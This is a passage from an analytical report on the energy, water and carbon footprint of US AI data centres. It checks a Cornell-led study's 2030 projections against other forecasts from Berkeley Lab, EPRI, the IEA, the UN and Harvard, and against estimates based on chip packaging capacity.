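The 73 percent cut in carbon is easier to break down. Going from the worst grid case to the best cuts emissions from 1.20 to 0.85 times the baseline, or by 29 percent. Adding the 11 percent from efficiency brings the cut to 37 percent. To reach 73 percent, better locations would have to remove 57 percent of the remaining emissions, more than the 39 percent saved by moving from the dirtiest regions to the cleanest on the 2023 grid. The worst case may also include unusually inefficient data centres, which would mean location accounts for less of the cut. Otherwise, most of the cut depends on location, the one measure for which the universities give no carbon figure.

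The size of the worst case is also uncertain, but the 11 million tons of leftover emissions help in estimating it. In Cornell's release, that figure comes right after the statement that the high-renewables scenario lowers emissions by 15 percent. A 15 percent cut alone would leave 11 million tons only if emissions started at about 13 million, far below the bottom of the study's range. KTH and Oxford link the leftover emissions to the best case, so they are probably what remains after all three measures.

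If 11 million tons is what remains after a 73 percent cut from the worst case, the worst case is about 41 million tons. Adding 20 percent for a dirtier grid to 34 million, the middle of the headline range, also gives about 41 million. The worst case may therefore be a mid-range amount of AI on the dirtier grid, though the match could be a coincidence. If that reading is right, the cut from the ordinary baseline of 34 million tons would be about 68 percent.

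On its web page, PEESE, the team's laboratory, omits the worst-case baseline and describes the measures as cutting the 24 to 44 million tons by up to 73 percent. The wording in Cornell's release is safer because it includes that baseline.

### Why net zero by 2030 is unlikely

Net zero means that offsets or removals balance all remaining emissions. The Environmental Change Institute says the study identifies pathways to net zero by 2030, but those pathways work only with offsets, because efficiency alone cannot bring emissions to zero while the grid still burns gas and coal. KTH calls the goal unlikely without extensive use of carbon offsets and water restoration credits, which pay for projects that return water to rivers or aquifers.

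Offsetting the last 11 million tons would take 28 gigawatts of wind or 43 gigawatts of solar, which would generate 86 or 94 TWh a year if wind farms average 35 percent of their full output and solar farms 25 percent. Either is about as much electricity as 403 of the largest US data centres used in the year to April 2025. This capacity would have to be added to the wind and solar already in the model's high-renewables case, because a wind farm that would have been built anyway doesn't offset any of the remaining emissions.

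Another difficulty is that servers also run at night, when solar panels produce no power. Fortune reported in March on proposed accounting rules that would let companies count clean power only if it was generated in the same region and during the same hours as they used it. Under such rules, 43 gigawatts of solar could not cover night-time use without a lot of batteries. Water credits have a similar weakness, since water restored in one river basin does not help a town in another.

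Google, Amazon and Microsoft were moving away from their climate targets even before the recent gas projects. According to Environmental Health News, Google's emissions rose 11 percent in 2024 and Amazon's rose 6 percent, while Microsoft's were 10 percent above their 2021 level. Amazon and Microsoft say their climate goals have not changed.

### Redirecting the growth or limiting it

Fengqi You defends the siting advice on the grounds that most of the growth is still to come. He told Inside Climate News that Northern Virginia lacks the energy and water to support that growth sustainably, but that for new projects "we have a chance to decide right now". The researchers argue that redirecting projects could sharply reduce the damage without slowing the industry much. They also want tighter regulation, more disclosure and efficiency benchmarks for AI, similar to fuel economy standards for cars.

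Jean Su of the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, told the same outlet that "unfettered data center growth is not an inevitability" and that residents should have a say in whether a project benefits them. In a report announced in *AI Data Center Boom Threatens U.S. Climate Goals*, the group estimates that data centres could take up 44 percent of the power-sector emissions allowed under the country's 2035 climate target. Every other sector would then have to increase its cuts by 60 percent.

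Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues offer some support for her view. They attribute about 97 percent of the projected growth in data-centre emissions from 2024 to 2030 to greater electricity use and about 3 percent to changes in location, and they conclude that nudging companies towards better sites would do little. That conclusion goes further than their calculation, which covers only the sites that companies have already chosen and doesn't show what would happen if a policy sent every company to the cleanest regions.

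The Cornell-led study's own figures are better evidence for Su's point. Electricity use in 2030 is 59 percent lower in its lowest demand scenario than in its highest, while the best grid and the best efficiency together cut worst-case carbon by 37 percent. How much AI companies build therefore matters more than either of those measures. The study does not account for what people would lose by having less AI, so it cannot show whether limiting growth is worthwhile.

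Some local governments are limiting data centre construction. In November 2026, Loudoun County, at the centre of Northern Virginia's cluster, paused approvals of data centres and substations for 12 months (Cornfield 2026, *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*). The pause might reduce total construction or just send projects elsewhere. A project that moved to West Texas would be following the siting advice, but if it burned its own gas, its carbon emissions would be around 0.5 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, so the move would save little or no carbon.

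## How to compare it with other projections

The footprint depends heavily on the amount of AI that companies build, so other forecasts of data centre demand are an obvious check on the study. But few of them count the same thing, so comparing headline numbers can create a false disagreement or hide a real one.

### What to check first

Most forecasts cover all data centres, not only AI servers. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2026), projects that US data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843. That total includes ordinary servers, storage, networking and cooling but not cryptocurrency mining. The power industry's EPRI, which includes mining, projects 380 to 790 TWh.

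The 295 and 612 TWh in Masanet's worked example are EPRI figures for computing alone. They probably come from the same two scenarios as EPRI's 380 and 790 TWh, which are both about 29 percent higher, roughly what cooling and other overhead would add.

World totals are another source of confusion. In June 2026 United Nations University, the UN's research arm, published *Environmental Cost of Artificial Intelligence*. According to WaterWorld's *UN study raises alarm over AI's growing water and energy footprint*, the report estimates that data centres worldwide used 448 TWh in 2025 and will use 945 TWh by 2030. Despite the report's title, those totals cover all data centres, not just AI. The International Energy Agency (IEA) had already projected 945 TWh for 2030 in 2025, so the UN figure adds little independent evidence.

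Projections are harder to compare in gigawatts than in terawatt-hours. EPRI's high scenario is 94 gigawatts in Scott's (2026) slides in *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI*, close to the average draw for 790 TWh a year. Smith and colleagues estimate that their 649 TWh would need 148 gigawatts of grid connections, because data centres use only about half the capacity they request. Their projection therefore looks larger than EPRI's in gigawatts, although it is smaller in terawatt-hours.

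Percentages are also hard to compare when projections use different national totals. EPRI's high scenario is 17 percent of US electricity in 2030 and Berkeley Lab's is 15.3 percent, but Berkeley Lab's is the larger amount. Its percentage is lower because it uses a higher forecast of the national total, about 5,500 TWh. The choice of total may also explain the ten-percent claim by Oxford and KTH, which is wrong for current consumption. The study's 532 TWh is 9.7 percent of 5,500 TWh, so the universities may have described a share of 2030 electricity as a share of today's.

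Water forecasts need more checks because they may or may not include the water used in power generation. Berkeley Lab's 2024 report estimated that US data centres directly consumed 17 billion gallons in 2023 and indirectly consumed 12 times as much, according to Latitude Media's *Data centers hidden water footprint is linked to the grid*. Comparing the direct figure with the study's 193 to 297 billion gallons, which include power generation, would be misleading.

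Withdrawals are larger still. Trellis' *The hidden water liability of AI data centers* reported that the nonprofit Ceres put withdrawals for power generation in just seven states at 3 to 4 trillion gallons. ESG Dive reported Ceres' projection that indirect use could rise by 4.1 to 7.6 trillion gallons by 2030. That increase alone is more than 20 times the study's range, and amounts that large are almost certainly withdrawals too.

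Some forecasts predict how much capacity water utilities will need. Gizmodo's *US data centers could require as much water as New York City* reports an estimate that US data centres will need 697 million to 1.45 billion gallons a day of new peak capacity by 2030. Utilities build for the hottest days, so multiplying those figures by 365 would greatly overstate annual use.

A few totals also include water used to make the hardware. The forecast in Tom's Hardware's *AI is set to consume up to 600 billion gallons of water* seems to be one of them. PulseAugur's *AI's energy use to consume 600B gallons of water by 2030*, an automated news summary, describes the figure as a global annual total that includes manufacturing. That is weak evidence, and the figure's original source is unclear.

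The year matters as well. The US Energy Information Administration projects that data centre servers will use 446 to 818 TWh in 2050, a range similar to those the other forecasts give for different years (OK Energy Today, *Data center electricity use on the rise*, 2026).

The table also includes a forecast by Bluefield Research, a water consultancy, which covers indirect consumption only.

| Projection | What it counts | Where | When | Amount |
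|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Electricity** | | | | **TWh a year** |
| Cornell-led study | AI servers | US | 2030 | 220–532 |
| Smith and colleagues | All data centres, no crypto mining | US | 2030 | 649 (521–843) |
| EPRI | All data centres and crypto mining | US | 2030 | 380–790 |
| IEA (2025) | All data centres | US | 2030 | about 430 |
| OK Energy Today | Data centre servers only | US | 2050 | 446–818 |
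| WaterWorld | All data centres | World | 2030 | 945 |
| **Water** | | | | **Billion gallons a year** |
| Cornell-led study | AI servers, direct and indirect consumption | US | 2030 or yearly average | 193–297 |
| Latitude Media | All data centres, direct and indirect consumption | US | 2028 | about 440 |
| Bluefield Research | All data centres, indirect consumption | US | 2030 | 91 |
| Tom's Hardware | AI, apparently including manufacturing | World | 2030 | up to 600 |
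| **Carbon** | | | | **Million metric tons a year** |
| Cornell-led study | AI servers | US | 2030 or yearly average | 24–44 |
| *Financial Times* | 60 planned data centres | US | Once fully operational | 101.5 |

### Where 220 to 532 TWh falls

Forecasts for all data centres are comparable with the study only once servers that don't run AI are excluded. ENGIE Resources' *Data Center Forecasts Continue to Rise* (2026) cites an EPRI estimate that AI accounts for 15 to 25 percent of data centre electricity today. Berkeley Lab's total for 2024 is 192 TWh, so everything other than AI used about 150 TWh.

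That remainder will probably grow. In the shipment forecasts that Smith and colleagues use, servers without AI chips rise from about 4.4 million a year in 2024 to 6.2 million in 2030, or by 40 percent. If their electricity use rises as much, they will need 210 TWh. Subtracting 150 to 210 TWh from each forecast leaves these rough amounts for AI in 2030:

- IEA: 220 to 280 TWh
- Berkeley Lab's central case: 440 to 500 TWh
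- Berkeley Lab's full range: 310 to 690 TWh
- EPRI's full range: 170 to 640 TWh

The study's range is consistent with other projections. Its low end matches the IEA's projection, and its high end is only a little above Berkeley Lab's central case. Later forecasts suggest that demand is more likely to fall in the upper half of the range, and they don't rule out demand above it.

EPRI's slides plot nine forecasts on one chart, which makes the evidence look broader than it is. Six are EPRI's own low, medium and high scenarios from 2024 and 2026. The other three come from the IEA, the consultancy BCG and the investment bank Jefferies.

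Not all forecasters have raised their numbers. Berkeley Lab's 2024 report projected that data centres would use 6.7 to 12 percent of US electricity by 2028. The 2026 update looks much higher mainly because it runs to 2030. Its central figure for 2028, 464 TWh, is in the middle of the old range. The laboratory also lowered its estimate for past years, mostly because fewer AI chips had shipped in 2023 and 2024 than it had thought. EPRI did raise its forecast, by about 60 percent, mainly because companies had announced or started building many more projects.

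### Real disagreements about future demand

The IEA and Berkeley Lab count the same thing with broadly similar methods, so the gap between 430 and 649 TWh is a real disagreement. Smith and colleagues trace it to different assumptions about how many servers and AI chips will ship. Their data run to November 2025, while the IEA published in early 2025. But for lack of better data, they assign all the world's custom AI chips, such as Google's, to US data centres, which probably makes their figure somewhat too high.

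How heavily the chips will be used is just as uncertain. When Smith and colleagues assume that servers answering users' requests are busier and draw more power when idle, the 2030 total rises from 649 to 782 TWh with the same number of servers. Shortening the average life of AI chips from five years to four lowers the total to 590 TWh.

EPRI's range depends on how many planned projects companies complete and how quickly they fill them. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) seems to expect much slower growth than EPRI or Berkeley Lab. The EIA's low estimate for 2050 is below Berkeley Lab's central case for 2030, even after allowing for the cooling and other equipment that the EIA's figure leaves out.

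Smith and colleagues don't model shortages of grid power or changes in regulation. Their central case requires 17.4 gigawatts of new grid connections a year, so connection delays like those in Texas and Northern Virginia could make its projection too high.

### Estimating demand from chip packaging

Analysts can also forecast AI's electricity use from chip production. Most advanced AI chips go through a packaging process called CoWoS, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC controls nearly all the capacity. Analysts can estimate how many chips that capacity allows, then multiply that number by the power each chip draws.

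Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher in Amsterdam, used this approach in 2025 to estimate that AI systems worldwide could draw up to 23 gigawatts by the end of that year. He later combined his power estimates with carbon and water data from technology companies' environmental reports to estimate a 2025 footprint of roughly 33 to 80 million tons of carbon dioxide and 313 to 765 billion litres of water. His carbon range overlaps with the Cornell-led study's 24 to 44 million tons, but it covers the whole world and an earlier year, so the overlap doesn't confirm either estimate.

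The capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, which tracks how much of it the main chip designers use, puts it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of the 2025 supply.

A rough calculation shows what this means for electricity. Epoch AI estimates that about 600,000 wafers were available for chips produced in 2025. The other inputs here are round guesses:

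- 600,000 wafers with 15 chips each make 9 million chips.
- At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, they could draw 13.5 gigawatts.
- At 60 percent of that on average, they would use 71 TWh a year.
- With a PUE of 1.2, the total is 85 TWh.

If half of those chips go to the United States, one year's production adds about 43 TWh. Five years of chips made at the 2025 rate would use about 213 TWh if all of them were still running. The bottom of the study's range needs almost no growth in chip packaging after 2025, and the top needs average production about 2.5 times the 2025 level. These guesses could easily be wrong by half, but chip supply doesn't look like a reason to think the range is too high. Electricity supply is a better reason, because chips can't run until they have a grid connection.

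Wafer counts are a better basis for comparing projections than chip counts. Smith and colleagues report that one supplier of market data cut its forecasts of chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half while expected revenue rose, because manufacturers are moving to fewer, larger chips. Larger chips draw more power, so a lower chip count doesn't mean lower power demand.

This test is only partly independent. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) describe the Cornell-led team's own method as a "supply-chain bottleneck approach". If packaging capacity is a poor guide to the number of working servers, both estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

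### Water forecasts differ mostly in what they count

Bluefield puts data centres' indirect water consumption at 54 billion gallons in 2025. Berkeley Lab's 2024 report implies about 204 billion for 2023, when data centres used less electricity. Both figures are for past years, so different views of AI's future can't explain the fourfold gap.

Reservoir evaporation can probably explain the difference between the water estimates. Bluefield's figure is equivalent to about 1 litre per kilowatt-hour, close to the factor of 1.11 in Masanet's review, which leaves out hydropower. Berkeley Lab's is equivalent to 4 to 5 litres, which is hard to reach without counting a lot of evaporation. At Bluefield's rate, generating 220 to 532 TWh for AI servers would consume 58 to 141 billion gallons, far less than the study's total even after adding some water for cooling.

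The United Nations University figure is even higher. NationofChange's *Study finds AI data centers could consume as much water as basic* (2026) reported that by 2030 the water use would equal the basic needs of 1.3 billion people. If each person needs only 20 litres a day, that is 9.5 trillion litres a year, or 10 litres for each of the 945 billion kilowatt-hours. At 50 litres a day, it is 25 litres per kilowatt-hour. Ordinary power plants consume less than 5, so the estimate must include other water use, most likely from reservoirs and perhaps for growing or extracting fuel.

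The forecast of 600 billion gallons is about 2.3 trillion litres, a quarter of the lower of those two amounts. If the United States accounts for about half, its share would be near the top of the study's range. That match supports the study's projection only if the forecast has a similar scope, and the forecast isn't useful as a check until its source is clear.

### What an estimate of today's data centres can test

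The Harvard estimate of 82 TWh of electricity and 25.7 million metric tons of emissions is the most detailed evidence on actual sites since the Cornell-led study came out. It was published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026 and covers May 2024 to April 2025. LAist's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026) included the widely repeated claim that the 400 largest US data centres emitted more than Denmark. Dominici (2026), in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*, more cautiously describes their emissions as roughly equal to Denmark's.

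The researchers began with 675 sites from a commercial database and kept the 403 whose floor area they could confirm, checking them against satellite images. These sites had an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts, or 16.1 gigawatts in total. The team estimated electricity use from this capacity, not from meter readings. Data centres rarely run at full capacity, so the team assumed an average load of 58 percent, which gives 82 TWh over a year. Loads of 48 and 70 percent give 68 and 99 TWh. The team then assigned each site the average power mix of its grid region.

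The emissions figure changed a lot before publication. The June 2026 preprint gave 45 million tons for the same 82 TWh, or 545 grams per kilowatt-hour. Like the earlier draft's figure, that is too high for the fuel mix. With 38 percent gas and 15 percent coal, the result should be about 300 grams. The preprint labels one of its regional factors a "combustion" intensity, which in the government data means emissions divided only by the output of plants that burn fuel. Applying such a factor to all electricity would nearly double the result. The team probably corrected this error, because multiplying 545 by the 54 percent fossil share gives 294 grams, close to the published 313.

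An older estimate by the same group probably had the same problem. *AI’s emissions are about to skyrocket even further*, from the Wisconsin Energy Institute, put emissions from 2,132 US data centres at 105 million tons in the year to August 2024. Even if those sites had used all of Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh, their emissions would average about 550 grams per kilowatt-hour. At 313 grams per kilowatt-hour, 192 TWh would produce 60 million tons.

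The Harvard figure of 25.7 million tons doesn't show that the study's lower projection of 24 million has already come true. The Harvard data can't separate AI from other computing, and they leave out AI servers in smaller data centres and in the 272 sites that the team dropped. Guidi and colleagues warn that the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

The Harvard estimate is more useful for testing inputs that depend less on the number of AI servers, such as carbon intensity and location. Its carbon intensity already cast doubt on the study's headline figures, but its geography supports the study. Virginia accounts for about a quarter of the electricity and Oregon for 13 percent, and these are also the first two states in the study's projected order of construction.

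A single year is of little help in judging the growth in demand. Edwards (2026), in *America’s biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries*, quotes Gianluca Guidi, the Harvard estimate's lead author, saying that electricity use and emissions could already be substantially larger in 2026. Öko-Institut estimates that all US data centres used 247 TWh in 2025, which is 55 TWh more than Berkeley Lab's figure for 2024. If AI servers used about 40 TWh in 2024, even the Cornell-led study's highest scenario requires an increase of only about 22 TWh in the first year, assuming steady percentage growth. But the 55 TWh difference may come from different methods rather than growth. Repeating the Harvard estimate with the same assumptions and sites, plus any new sites, would be a much better test.
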